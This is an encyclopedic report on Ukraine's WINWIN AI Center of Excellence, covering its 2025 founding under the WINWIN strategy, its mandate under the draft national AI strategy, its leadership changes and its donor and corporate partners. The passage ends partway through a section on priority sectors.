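# Ukraine's WINWIN AI Center of Excellence: founding, mandate and structure

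## How the Center was founded

The WINWIN AI Center of Excellence ("the Center") is a unit of Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Its staff build artificial intelligence (AI) tools for the state and promote the use of AI in public services, defense, education, health care and business. The ministry opened the Center in Kyiv in early February 2025, almost three years after the start of Russia's full-scale invasion. "Center of excellence" is a term from corporate management for a team that gathers expertise in one technology and helps the rest of an organization use it.

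Ukraine's government created the ministry in 2019 to move public services online. Its best-known product is Diia, a state app and web portal where Ukrainians get documents and services. Officials planned from the start to add AI to both Diia and Mriia, the state's educational app for schools. Mykhailo Fedorov headed the ministry when the Center opened and was also vice prime minister for innovation, education, science and technology. By late March 2026 he had become defense minister, as Komersant Ukrainian reported in *AI specialists from the Ministry of Digital Transformation have moved*.

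Ukraine had an AI policy before it had the Center. The Cabinet of Ministers approved a Concept for the Development of AI in December 2020, and a roadmap for AI regulation followed in 2023 and a white paper in 2024. The Ministry of Digital Transformation later judged, in its 2026 draft *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, that the 2020 concept had no useful instruments left. The Center, however, came out of a wider innovation program.

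### The WINWIN strategy

WINWIN is the brand name of Ukraine's strategy for digital innovation until 2030, which the Cabinet approved on 31 December 2024. The ministry wrote it with the Ministry of Education and Science and BRDO, a Ukrainian office that works on better regulation. According to dev.ua's *The government has approved a strategy for digital innovation development until 2030*, a cybersecurity project of the American aid agency USAID supported the strategy as a whole, and a British-funded project called Innovation Ecosystem helped structure the plans for individual sectors.

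There are 14 priority sectors. Some of their names are unclear to outsiders, so the table includes examples from the summary on dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site.

| Sector | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| DefenseTech | robotic weapons, sensors, AI for the military |
| MedTech | bionic prostheses, health apps, AI in health care |
| BioTech | biotechnology for farming and quality of life |
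| GreenTech | energy storage, smart grids, biomethane |
| EdTech | personalized learning, platforms for retraining |
| AgroTech | automated harvesting, restoration of degraded land |
| AI | Ukrainian-language AI, systems that support decisions |
| XR | immersive technology, virtual copies of cities and factories |
| AUV | driverless farm machines, trucks and ships |
| Semiconductors | microelectronics and its supply chains |
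| Secure Cyberspace | cyber defense, insurance against cyber risk |
| SpaceTech | small satellites, ground infrastructure |
| GovTech | digital public services, automated procedures |
| Fluid economy | business rules and export support for digital services |

Eleven further aims apply across the sectors, including deregulation, access to finance and the protection of intellectual property. The last aim listed on Digital State UA's English-language government page, *WINWIN*, is a center of excellence for each priority sector. Fedorov's January 2025 description of such centers, quoted by 112.ua, was broad enough to fit almost any kind of body. He called them "special spaces where experts, resources, and innovations combine" to develop key industries.

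AI was the first sector to get its own center. The ministry later set up one for education technology with the Ministry of Education and Science and partners including UNICEF and Google for Education, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches the WINWIN EdTech Center of Excellence*.

### Order No. 1351-р and item 68

The Cabinet approved the strategy by order No. 1351-р. The order also contains an operational plan for 2025–2027, which lists numbered measures with a deadline and responsible bodies for each. The ministry's draft AI strategy describes the Center as "launched under item 68" of this plan. It refers to an "international AI centre of excellence" that would study best practice in AI and bring it into the work of the state.

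The item is worded differently in the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Додаток до листа Мінцифри* ("Annex to the ministry's letter"), a progress report on the plan from 2026. There, the measure is to create an "innovation cluster that will unite research institutions, universities, startups and private companies" ("інноваційного кластера, який об'єднає наукові установи, заклади вищої освіти, стартапи та приватні компанії") in the field of AI and "the development of solutions for government" ("розробки рішень у сфері урядування").

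So item 68 does not include a center of excellence. The word "international" appears only in the expected results, which include stronger international leadership for Ukraine in these fields. The ministry called the Center an "international competence center" ("міжнародний центр компетенцій") later, when it reported on the item. A summary in the OECD's AI policy database supports this reading. *Operational Plan for the WINWIN Strategy* (2025) lists an AI innovation cluster among the plan's objectives, and the only center of excellence it mentions is for AI in energy security and smart grids.

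Work on item 68 runs from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2027. The plan assigns it to six parties:

- the Ministry of Digital Transformation
- the Ministry of Education and Science
- the Ministry of Economy, Environment and Agriculture
- the Ministry of Energy
- the National Academy of Sciences
- universities, if they agree to take part

In the progress report, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine marked its share as done well ahead of the deadline, citing the opening of the Center as proof. The economy ministry wrote in February 2026 that it had played no part in creating the cluster during 2025. The education ministry and the academy sent no information, and the universities' entry is blank. The energy ministry had offered its help in January 2025, before the launch, and had asked the operators of the national power grid and the gas transmission system for proposals. The gas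 operator replied on 23 January that it was ready to join the cluster and contribute expertise. The report contains no sign that anyone took up these offers.

"Done" therefore shows only that one ministry opened one unit. The report offers no evidence of a working cluster of institutes, universities and companies. The ministry applied the word generously elsewhere too, marking its share of a measure on AI pilots in health care as done while it was still agreeing terms with hospitals for one of the two pilots.

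The plan uses nearly the same wording about clusters for medical technology, agricultural technology and cybersecurity. This suggests that item 68 was a standard measure into which the ministry fitted the Center, and that the Center derives more directly from the strategy's promise of one center per sector. The timing supports this reading, because officials were already looking for someone to run the Center before the Cabinet adopted the order. Fedorov recalled at the launch that the ministry had first advertised the job at IT Arena, a technology conference held in Lviv each autumn, as dev.ua reported in *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has launched Ukraine's first AI Center*.

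### The launch in February 2025

The ministry presented the Center in Kyiv, most probably on 4 February 2025. Danshyna (2025) wrote in the earliest dated report, dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has created an artificial intelligence unit*, time-stamped 18:51 that evening, that the launch took place "today". A notice from the National Repository of Academic Texts, *Центр передового досвіду з розробки та інтеграції ШІ* (2025), followed on 5 February. The ministry marked the anniversary on 5 February 2026 in the WINWIN AI Center of Excellence's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026), but its phrase "one year ago" could refer to either day.

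In the ministry's release, *Launch of WINWIN AI Center of Excellence*, Fedorov promised to build AI into all of the ministry's projects that year and said that Ukraine should be among the top three countries in integrating and using AI by 2030. The ministry named no ranking for measuring this. Fedorov was more cautious about building models. Danshyna quoted him as saying that Ukraine could not promise a competitor to OpenAI or DeepSeek in 2025, but that the ministry would do all it could to produce one.

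He also said that AI was already widely used in the war. According to dev.ua, he mentioned its use in decoding satellite images and in targeting systems for drones that have to work under electronic jamming. The military was also building a database of battlefield video that could be used to train models to recognize targets.

Oleksandr Borniakov, his deputy for the IT industry, said AI could plan a pupil's individual course of learning, identify targets, diagnose diseases and make a business more profitable. He said the ministry's task was to find effective ways to use it in each of these fields. Valeria Ionan, his deputy for European integration, explained how the Center fit into the strategy. She said similar centers would follow in all the priority sectors to explore innovations, run pilot projects in Ukraine and bring in investors and partners. She added that the ministry was already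 talking to foreign governments and companies about carrying out the strategy jointly.

The British ambassador, Martin Harris, said he was "amazed" that Ukraine was still developing successfully after three years of full-scale war, and that Britain could learn from its resilience and creativity. He linked the Center to the hundred-year partnership agreement that Keir Starmer and Volodymyr Zelenskyy had signed the month before, and described innovation as one of the agreement's pillars. He also said at the event that he expected the Center to create jobs and add to economic growth, dev.ua reported.

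The ministry introduced Danylo Tsvok as the Center's head and said the Center would work as a "project incubator". The team would collect requests for better procedures and services, develop AI tools with businesses to meet those requests, test the tools and move them into services for citizens and civil servants. First-year targets included 16 pilots and a national large language model, an AI system trained on text to produce and interpret language.

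### British help with the concept

According to the release, the ministry initiated the Center, and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) and the consulting firm Deloitte UK supported the development of its concept. The release does not specify what the two contributed, who wrote which part or what the work cost. In a shorter English version, Digital State UA's *WINWIN AI Center of Excellence launched in Ukraine*, the credit is for developing the Center itself, which may just be looser wording. The safest reading is that the British side gave advice at the design stage and the Ukrainian side made the decision.

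Britain's Good Governance Fund has paid for economic and governance reform in Ukraine since 2016, according to the FCDO's *Business Case* (2024). The fund included the Innovation Ecosystem project, which helped with the WINWIN sector plans. AI was one of those sectors, so the Center's concept may have grown out of the same project, but the ministry did not connect the two at the launch.

Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's procurement database, lists a £250,000 FCDO award to Deloitte LLP for digital assistance under a memorandum between Britain, Ukraine and Estonia. The contract began on 13 October 2025, eight months after the launch, so it cannot have paid for the earlier help with the concept.

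British support was especially valuable at the time because, as Danshyna pointed out, USAID, the ministry's main donor, was under threat of closure. Citing Forbes Ukraine, she put American funding at no less than $40.5 million, almost four times the European Union's. USAID had also paid for the ministry's previous project on AI regulation.

### The first press coverage

Much of the early coverage repeated the press release. *AI for the state, business and education*, from the news agency UNN, kept the release's lists and most of its quotations but left out Harris and the credit to Britain. Odessa Journal's *Ministry of Digital Transformation launches Ukraine's first AI center of excellence* reproduced the release almost in full and added nothing.

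The technology press reported details that were missing from the release and are more useful than the speeches for judging what the ministry had founded. Danshyna, writing for ITC.ua, described the trouble over donors and, citing the IT site DOU, the kinds of specialist the Center wanted to hire. The fullest account, in dev.ua, reported that the Center had two people on the day it opened, that donors would pay for most of the staff, and that it was not a separate legal entity. Borniakov would not disclose what the launch had cost.

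The following day, dev.ua's *The newly created AI Center of Excellence* covered the recruitment of the research team. For another article, *AI Center of Excellence*, the site asked outside AI experts how relevant and realistic they thought the project was.

The two technology outlets report different figures for one of Fedorov's longer-term goals, the growth of Ukrainian AI startups. dev.ua reports a goal of at least 50% a month, and Danshyna reports at least 50% a year. Fedorov almost certainly meant the yearly figure, because growth of 50% a month would multiply the sector's size by about 130 in a year.

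## What the Center is authorised to do

The Center has been responsible for building tools since it opened. Until 2028, it would also share responsibility for coordinating how other public bodies use AI under a draft strategy. The draft does not give it the power to enforce binding rules on AI.

Formal authority over AI policy lies with the ministry. The government made it responsible for policy on AI, robotics and semiconductors in April 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Government expands Ministry of Digital powers* (2025). The Center is not a separate legal entity, so its formal decisions presumably have to go out in the ministry's name. The nearest thing it has to a public mandate is a list of six goals on its website, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *WINWIN AI Center of Excellence*:

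1. Transform public administration by developing AI products.
2. Integrate AI into the defense sector, to help Ukraine win on the battlefield and in cyberspace.
3. Build AI sovereignty (the state's ability to run AI on its own terms) through a national large language model and Ukraine's own technical infrastructure.
4. Foster a professional AI community and promote the use of AI across society.
5. Encourage the use of AI in science and research.
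6. Make Ukrainian businesses more competitive by bringing AI into their processes and products.

The first three goals are mostly about building and the last three about promotion. None gives the Center a say over another ministry's AI projects or mentions standards, risks or compliance.

The early announcements also describe the Center as a builder of technology. According to *Launch of WINWIN AI Center of Excellence*, it would focus first on AI tools for the public and defense sectors. Two months later, *Ministry of Digital presented analytics of AI sectoral direction within WINWIN* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025) called it a future "platform for testing and scaling technologies". The ministry's AI portal, *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, has separate headings for regulation and implementation and lists the Center under implementation.

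### The draft AI strategy

The Center's coordinating role comes from the draft AI strategy. In an earlier English version, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine named itself and the Center "the principal coordinators" for 2026–2028, responsible for building capacity and ensuring compliance with regulatory requirements. The ministry's *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року* ("Strategy for the development of artificial intelligence in Ukraine until 2030"), the version prepared for the Cabinet in June 2026, still makes the two the main coordinators, but for "preparing for" compliance. The English text is a courtesy translation, which may explain part of the difference. The weaker wording is more realistic, since Ukraine will have no AI law to comply with for much of 2026–2028.

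The Cabinet does not appear to have adopted the strategy by early December 2026. The June text leaves the date and number of the Cabinet order blank, and no report of an approval seems to have followed. The Center's coordinating role is therefore still a proposal.

According to ERR News' *Ukraine unveils national AI strategy developed with Estonian experts*, the ministry first presented the draft in Kyiv in 2025 after working with Estonian experts, and Estonia's development agency funded that work with nearly €250,000. The ministry asked for public feedback in March 2026 and held a formal consultation from 15 to 30 June. Around July, dev.ua's *"AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations* reported that the Cabinet was preparing to approve the draft.

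TELAS, an association of telecom operators, was the only organization to take part in the June consultation. In its report on the results, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine accepted two of TELAS's three proposals, including one that the future AI regulator should not duplicate the powers of other state bodies. The ministry rejected a sentence warning that state platforms must not lead to a state monopoly of the market. It replied that competition law already covers this and that the Antimonopoly Committee enforces it. TELAS's concern was reasonable, since the ministry both builds AI products and coordinates the market for them.

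### How the governance model would work

Under the draft, each ministry introduces AI through a team led by its Chief Digital Transformation Officer (CDTO), the deputy head responsible for digital work. The team includes a person designated to handle AI. The digital ministry supplies shared methods and technical components, including a planned platform called Agentic GovStack for building, testing and running AI systems.

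From 2026 to 2028 the state would rely mainly on "soft law": voluntary codes of conduct, standards, procurement requirements and a "sandbox" where developers can test products before full regulation applies. An AI law and a Unified Digital Regulator would follow in 2028–2030, and the regulator would take over supervision and enforcement.

The Ministry of Digital Transformation calls this a matrix model, meaning that central coordination runs across each ministry's separate responsibilities. In the earlier version, the central executive bodies were responsible for transforming their own sectors. In the June version, the ministry assigns that responsibility to itself. This may be a drafting error, because in the next paragraph ministries still deploy AI through their own teams. If it is deliberate, it moves considerable authority to one ministry.

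The accompanying plan, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026) ("Operational plan of measures for 2026–2028"), shows the division of work more clearly. It contains 63 measures and names the Center as responsible for none of them. It assigns even the Ukrainian large language model, one of the Center's six goals, to the ministry and the state enterprise Diia. The Center may well do some of this work under the ministry's name.

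These are the measures that matter most for deciding who may do what:

| Planned measure | Responsible bodies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Give CDTOs powers to coordinate and monitor AI | digital ministry | December 2026 |
| Submit an AI bill to the Cabinet | digital ministry | December 2026 |
| Publish information on algorithms used in public services | digital ministry, Diia state enterprise | December 2027 |
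| Submit a bill on the Unified Digital Regulator to the Cabinet | digital ministry, communications regulator, justice, finance and economy ministries | June 2028 |
| Approve guidance on buying AI systems | economy and digital ministries | December 2028 |
| Approve a classification of AI systems by risk | defense and digital ministries, Security Service, State Service of Special Communications | December 2028 |

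A bill that reaches the Cabinet in June 2028 must still pass parliament, so the regulator is unlikely to be working when the second phase starts. At its first meeting as an observer on the European AI Board, in October 2025, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine raised the need for support in developing regulatory institutions, according to its *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025). The AI law may come sooner. SUD.UA's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026) reported that by June 2026 a working group under a parliamentary committee had already met to prepare a bill.

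### An example: a ministry that wants an AI tool

If the ministry responsible for social policy wanted software that reads benefit applications and suggests who qualifies, that would be a sensitive use. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, in a chapter on Ukraine with evidence up to June 2025, lists assessing eligibility for benefits as an example of a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. Ukraine plans to align its own law with that Act.

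The proposal would come from the ministry's CDTO. Neither the strategy nor the plan specifies who must approve it or whether the Center must see it. The earlier version of the strategy listed a procedure for selecting AI projects and scaling them across the public sector, which might have filled this gap, but the matching list of results in the June version omits it. The coordinators also cannot require a ministry to plan for AI. The target is for every state body to approve an internal AI plan by December 2028, but the operational plan lists the other ministries as taking part "by consent" ("за згодою").

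The CDTO's team could build the tool itself, hire a company or turn to the Center, which invites government organizations on its website to integrate AI into their services. I found no rule for choosing between these options. Agentic GovStack, which would give all ministries a common base to build on, is not due until December 2028.

The social policy ministry would probably pay from its own budget or with donor money. The Ministry of Digital Transformation wrote in its explanatory note to the Cabinet that the strategy needs no additional budget funds. The bodies responsible for each measure would use their normal allocations, with foreign aid and EU programs as further sources. No rule was found for a tool that is not in the plan. The earlier version also promised central control of spending on AI projects, but this too is absent from the June list of results. The strategy builds on the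 National Informatization Program, an existing state mechanism that may give the digital ministry some say over the money, but the draft has no detail on how that would work for AI.

Checks on the tool's risks would be largely voluntary at first. By December 2027 the ministry plans to offer developers an online self-assessment based on HUDERIA, a Council of Europe method for judging how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The plan's one compulsory check is a security assessment before state AI projects go ahead, with rules due in December 2026. It is listed among the defense measures, so it may not apply to a benefits tool. I found no rule requiring anyone to check the effect on applicants' rights during the first phase.

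The timetable for risk checks is also awkward. In the earlier version, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation wanted at least 70% of high-risk systems to undergo a formal risk assessment by 2028. Under the June plan, the classification deciding which systems are high-risk isn't due until the end of 2028.

The social policy ministry can drop its own project, and the Center could presumably decline to build it. We found no rule that would let the Center stop the ministry from getting the same tool elsewhere. Only the future regulator would have clear powers of enforcement. People who lose a benefit because of the tool also have less protection under the June version than under the earlier one, which promised an "unconditional right" to challenge automated decisions. The June version's shorter passage on the agentic state (an administration in which AI carries out routine tasks) omits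 that right.

### The advisory committee

Ukraine also has an Expert Advisory Committee on the Development of AI under the Ministry of Digital Transformation. According to the ministry's *AI Committee*, its chairman is Oleksii Molchanovskyi of the Ukrainian Catholic University. The co-chair, Tymofiy Mylovanov, is president of the Kyiv School of Economics and heads the subgroup on regulation. Other subgroups cover public administration, education, and defense and security. The members include computer scientists, lawyers, company managers and people from civil society groups.

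In the benefits example, the committee could comment on the general policy, but it has no formal role in any of the steps. The operational plan assigns it no task. It is also not fully separate from the ministry, because its secretary is a ministry official and one of its members manages the ministry's AI unit, which the Center's website lists as part of the Center. The committee can bring in outside knowledge, but it is badly placed to act as a check.

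### Promoting AI and coordinating compliance

The OECD recommended something stronger, a permanent mechanism at the center of government that would carry out and oversee the national AI agenda, set common standards, monitor risks and coordinate across sectors and levels of government. Its model was South Korea's National AI Committee, which the president co-chairs with a private-sector leader. The committee includes seven ministers and has its own secretariat. The OECD also wanted Ukraine to strengthen the role of the CDTOs.

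The draft strategy follows the advice on CDTOs but rules out new "parallel" institutions. Ukraine would instead extend existing bodies to limit bureaucracy and avoid duplication. This is a sensible aim for a country that is at war and has few AI specialists to spare, and it does not strictly conflict with the OECD's advice, since an existing body could become the permanent mechanism. But the draft falls short of what the OECD had in mind, because it makes the ministry and the Center coordinators only for the first phase and gives them no clear power over other ministries.

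There are good reasons to let a builder coordinate, since its staff know how the tools fail and other ministries are more likely to listen to people who can also help them build something. The incentives are a problem, because the main target for the agentic state is the number of services that use AI on the state's online portal, which should rise from one in 2026 to 50 in 2028 and 100 in 2030. There is also a target for 75% of users to rate the use of AI in state services as safe, clear and fair by 2028, which counters this incentive. However, the ministry would monitor the strategy and evaluate its results itself, and would also draft both the AI law and the bill creating the regulator.

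One body can reasonably do both jobs as long as coordination means training, templates and advice. This becomes a problem when the Center has built the tool, because the ministry would then be advising on the compliance of its own product. The draft accounts for this in the later phase, when the regulator is supposed to meet EU standards of independence. Until then, the ministry could ask another existing body to review the Center's tools. The plan already involves the State Service of Special Communications in setting cybersecurity standards for AI, but includes no equivalent outside reviewer for the rights of the people affected.

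## Who runs the Center and who supports it

Roman Kyslyi, a specialist in Ukrainian language models, has run the Center since May 2026. Its first head and first technology chief left in March 2026 to build a similar center at the defense ministry. British aid and a few technology companies, most of them foreign, provide much of what the Center needs.

### The four parts

On the Center's page, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine lists a chief executive, a chief technology officer (CTO), an internal research and development team and the ministry's own AI unit, but does not explain what each does. Job advertisements and staff announcements give a better idea.

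The chief executive is responsible for carrying out national AI projects, according to IT Arena's conference biography *Danylo Tsvok*. The CTO is in charge of building the technology. dev.ua reported in *Danylo Tsvek headed the Defense AI Center "A1"* that under the first CTO, Dmytro Ovcharenko, the team created the assistant Diia.AI and began work on the AI Factory, a state computing facility.

The research team was to include data scientists, Python programmers and engineers who keep AI models running in live services. Danshyna reported plans for separate groups on language models and computer vision (image analysis). The first recruits would work on assistants for Diia and Mriia and on AI Legal, a tool for checking and drafting legal acts. The Center was also looking for business analysts, project managers and people to handle grants and foreign partners.

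The AI unit's role is the least clear. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine names Oleh Dubno as the unit's manager in an undated list of advisory committee members. The unit probably handles policy and administration, since the other three parts cover management and engineering, but the ministry has not published its duties.

### One leader with two titles

Danylo Tsvok, the first head, was both chief executive of the Center and Chief AI Officer of the ministry. Ovcharenko was both CTO of the Center and "AI CTO" of the ministry. Their ministry titles presumably gave them a say in AI projects elsewhere in the ministry.

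The distinction has since become less clear. When the ministry looked for a new head for the Center in spring 2026, it advertised for a Chief AI Officer, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs is looking for a Chief AI Officer*. On its AI portal, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine now lists Kyslyi as Chief AI Officer of the Center itself.

The OECD places the Chief AI Officer "at the Deputy Minister level". This probably refers to seniority rather than a formal title, because the ministry's announcements do not call either Tsvok or Kyslyi a deputy minister. The vacancy was for a "C-level manager", or top executive. Without the recognized government office of a deputy minister, a Chief AI Officer may have only as much influence with other ministries as the minister gives the post.

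### Legal form, staff and budget

No announcement suggests that the Center has become a separate legal entity since it opened, so the ministry or a donor has to sign contracts and employ people on its behalf.

The ministry does not appear to have published a budget for the Center for any year, or a headcount since opening day, when the team had two people. Without these figures, it is impossible to work out what the Center's products cost or how much of the work was done by its own staff rather than partners.

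A recruitment notice supports the early report that donors would pay for most of the staff. In *Head of AI Center of Excellence*, the East Europe Foundation, a Ukrainian non-profit, sought a contractor to lead the Center at the ministry's request. The post was part of a foreign aid project, the Digital Transformation Activity. The notice is undated and does not prove that Tsvok took the job on those terms. The same foundation recruited the head of the education technology center in October 2025 (*Competition for the position of WINWIN EdTech Center of Excellence Lead*), so this seems to be a regular way of staffing WINWIN centers.

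The arrangement lets the ministry hire specialists without paying for them entirely from its wartime budget. But aid projects end, sometimes abruptly, and USAID itself was under threat the week the Center opened. I found no record of who pays Kyslyi.

### Changes at the top

| Post | Holders since February 2025 | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Minister of digital transformation | Mykhailo Fedorov, until January 2026; Oleksandr Borniakov (acting), until July 2026; Oksana Ferchuk, from 16 July 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
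| Head of the Center | Danylo Tsvok, until March 2026; Roman Kyslyi, from May 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| CTO of the Center | Dmytro Ovcharenko, until March 2026; no successor found | – |

No further change seems to have been reported by early December 2026, so Ferchuk and Kyslyi are very probably still in their posts. The CTO's job may be vacant, or the ministry may have filled it without announcing it.

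Tsvok has a doctorate in economics. According to IT Arena, he had been deputy director for innovation at the National Intellectual Property Office and had led AI products at Metinvest Digital, the IT company of a steel and mining group. Ovcharenko, an engineer, had more than 17 years of IT experience and had directed the generative AI practice at SoftServe, a large Ukrainian software company, according to *Launch of WINWIN AI Center of Excellence*.

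Fedorov moved to the defense ministry in January 2026, and his deputy Borniakov became acting minister. Pylypiv (2026) wrote in *Кінець епохи Мінцифри?* ("The end of an era for the digital ministry?") that most people in the ministry expected Borniakov to get the job permanently, but that criticism from members of parliament made it hard to find the votes. Parliament appointed Ferchuk instead. By October the ministry's portal listed Borniakov as chair of the supervisory board of Brave1, the state's defense technology cluster.

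Ferchuk spent most of her career in telecoms, delivery companies and online business services. She joined the defense ministry as an adviser in 2022 and later became its deputy minister for digital transformation. She is the first head of the digital ministry from outside Fedorov's original team. In the August interview *"Знала Арахамію ще до війни"* ("I knew Arakhamia before the war"), Pylypiv and Poliakova (2026) asked her several times who had offered her the post, and she would not say. They noted that she had kept the deputy ministers and the existing strategy.

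Pylypiv argued that the ministry's influence had depended heavily on Fedorov's political weight and direct access to the president. If so, the change matters a good deal for the Center, which has no formal power over other ministries and needs a minister who can persuade them. Ferchuk appears to want the work to continue. In a November column, *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни* ("Creating a technological future during war"), she named sovereign AI as one of three areas for the ministry's next stage.

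### Kyslyi's priorities

The ministry appointed Kyslyi about seven weeks after Tsvok's departure became public. He has a doctorate from Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, where he also teaches, and has worked for Deloitte and Visa. In his spare time he helped organize UNLP, a conference on Ukrainian natural language processing.

dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has appointed Chief AI Officer* listed four directions for his work:

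- turning Diia.AI into a single point of contact with the state, with voice and the ability to offer services before people ask
- using AI agents in the ministry's internal processes, as part of the "agentic state"
- launching the national LLM and the AI Factory
- building partnerships with large technology companies and other governments, and supporting Ukrainian startups

According to the introduction to the English version, Kyslyi has already scaled up Diia.AI and developed the LLM. This looks like a translation error, because the article itself describes both as future work, and both projects began under Tsvok.

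Kyslyi was more specific in his first interview, Shevchenko's *"Від цього залежить наше майбутнє"* (2026) ("Our future depends on this"), for the broadcaster 24 Kanal. One of his priorities is open data, because a small model connected to good Ukrainian sources can give answers suited to Ukraine. He also wants more high-quality Ukrainian text for training. He said that Russian text is more plentiful online, so Russian propaganda gets into the training data.

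He said that Ukrainian products can hardly match the answers of the largest models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but that open models are now good enough for most tasks. This is a more modest aim than the eventual competitor to OpenAI that Fedorov talked about in 2025, and a more practical one for a small team.

### The move to A1

The defense ministry founded its own AI center, "A1", in March 2026. By the end of the month, Tsvok was its chief executive and Ovcharenko its CTO. Komersant Ukrainian reported that Fedorov announced the move. He had in effect taken the leaders of his old AI team with him.

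A1 works mainly on data. It also builds simulations for testing military software, computing infrastructure, and tools that units can use immediately. Tsvok told Hunder (2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*) that the goal was a single system to recommend decisions to commanders at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. In September the defense ministry was testing A1's SPECTR, a platform that looks for patterns in combat data and helps plan operations, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Міноборони тестує AI-платформу для аналізу бойових даних* ("The defense ministry is testing an AI platform for analyzing combat data").

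I found no published agreement on how the two centers divide defense work. The Center's website still lists defense among its goals, but none of Kyslyi's four directions mentions it. Most likely, A1 builds AI for the armed forces and the Center concentrates on civilian services, while the digital ministry continues to support private defense developers. Ferchuk reported in November that Brave1 had funded 116 grants worth more than 963 million hryvnias in about 100 days. It is hard to tell how much work moved to A1 because the ministry kept the Center's defense targets secret from the start.

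A1 soon lost its own patron, Fedorov, whose dismissal as defense minister in July 2026 was a surprise, according to Chiu's *Ukraine Cabinet Crisis Live* (2026). The center was still developing SPECTR two months later. Tsvok was still its head in late June, when LB.ua interviewed him for *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026) ("The question isn't how to reach 100% autonomy"), but I found no later confirmation. Ferchuk's years at the defense ministry may help the two centers work together.

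### British support through UK DIGIT

Britain helped with the Center's original concept and has continued to support the ministry through the Digitalisation for Growth, Integrity, and Transparency project (UK DIGIT). The Eurasia Foundation, an American non-profit, leads the project in partnership with the East Europe Foundation and BRDO, one of the bodies behind the WINWIN strategy. According to the Eurasia Foundation's *Digital Public Infrastructure Specialist*, UK DIGIT builds on earlier programs that include the Digital Transformation Activity, through which the ministry had sought a head for the Center.

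UK DIGIT's aims go far beyond AI and include better public services, economic recovery and opportunities for both countries through joint innovation. The project also works with other ministries. Its clearest contribution to the Center is the website, which the ministry built with the project's support.

UK DIGIT also hires AI specialists. In December 2025 it advertised for an expert to review technical documents on a contract lasting until 31 March 2026, according to Eurasia Foundation's *Artificial intelligence expert* (2025). It is unclear whether this expert worked for the Center. The project was still recruiting for July 2026, on contracts of up to nine months, so some British support may last into spring 2027. Britain also supported the creation of A1, so it has backed AI work in both ministries.

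### What the companies give and get

In January 2026, Tsvok described the Center's partnerships as a "joint-venture model" in the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *AI agents, WIN-WIN partnerships and a homegrown LLM*. He said the state gains expertise and access to advanced technology, while companies get to develop products for millions of users. He seems to have meant only that the two sides develop products together, not that they share ownership of a company, as the term usually implies.

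| Company | What it contributes | Where the state depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, the model behind Diia.AI | Google controls the model and can change it |
| ElevenLabs | voice technology for the assistant | the voice service relies on the company's models |
| Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator | joint development of the national LLM | depends on who owns and maintains the model |
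| NVIDIA | technology for the AI Factory | chips, software and replacements come from one supplier |
| Beyond.pl, a Polish data center operator | computing power, training for staff, help in designing the AI Factory | access lasts only as long as the agreement |

The state is also a valuable customer for the companies to cite when they seek other business. The Center's website promises businesses new uses for their products, "tested by the state and millions of Ukrainians". The ministry did not disclose in these announcements what it pays, who owns the results or what the companies may do with the data, so outsiders cannot judge whether the exchange is fair.

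In June 2026 the ministry and Google discussed the regulation of new technologies as well as servers for the AI agent in Diia, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Google допомагає Мінцифрі інтегрувати штучний інтелект у державні сервіси* ("Google is helping the digital ministry integrate AI into state services"). Governments often consult companies on regulation, but this ministry is due to draft the AI law and also relies on Google for its best-known AI product.

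### Partnerships and AI sovereignty

In its anniversary post, the WINWIN AI Center of Excellence wrote that it was laying the foundation for sovereign AI together with Google, Meta, NVIDIA, ElevenLabs and Deloitte. All five companies are foreign, which seems to conflict with the goal of sovereignty, though how seriously depends on the kind of help they provide.

Open models pose the smallest problem. Dev.ua reported that Ovcharenko said in a 2025 interview that countries usually base national LLMs on open models such as LLaMA, Mistral or Gemma and add text in their own language. Once the ministry downloads such a model, it can adapt and run it on its own computers, and the original developer cannot switch it off. The state also controls chips after they are delivered, although it will need replacements.

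Gemini, by contrast, stays under Google's control. Kyslyi said in June that sovereign AI means that personal and other data must remain in Ukraine. Diia.AI meets that standard only if no such data reach Google's systems abroad.

The agreement with Beyond.pl raises the same question. In *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation promised training without the risk of leaks, and the company's chief executive, Wojciech Stramski, spoke of AI "fully controlled by the state". But the plans include models that would help draft court decisions. If the company trains them at its data centers in Poland, court data might have to leave Ukraine, even if those centers are secure.

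The same agreement could also help end this dependence. It covers a language model for Diia, trained on data about government services, which could eventually take over work from Gemini. The Center's staff would also learn to use the kind of equipment planned for the AI Factory. Starting with borrowed technology is sensible for a country at war, provided the ministry can later move its services to its own models and computers.

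## Priority sectors, goals, results and reception

The Center's results so far are mostly in public administration. By April 2026 it had finished four AI tools, all for the state's own services and records. The national language model and the computing infrastructure, both due in the first year, were late.

### The sectors on paper and in practice

At the launch, the Ministry of Digital Transformation named defense, medicine, education and business as key areas for AI, with the public sector and defense first. Its sector analysis of April 2025 kept this order but gave detailed examples only for defense (automated weapons, drones and reconnaissance), cybersecurity (algorithms that predict attacks) and medicine (better diagnosis and prostheses connected to the nervous system). Cybersecurity was not among the key areas named at the launch, and the analysis covered education and business only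 in general terms.

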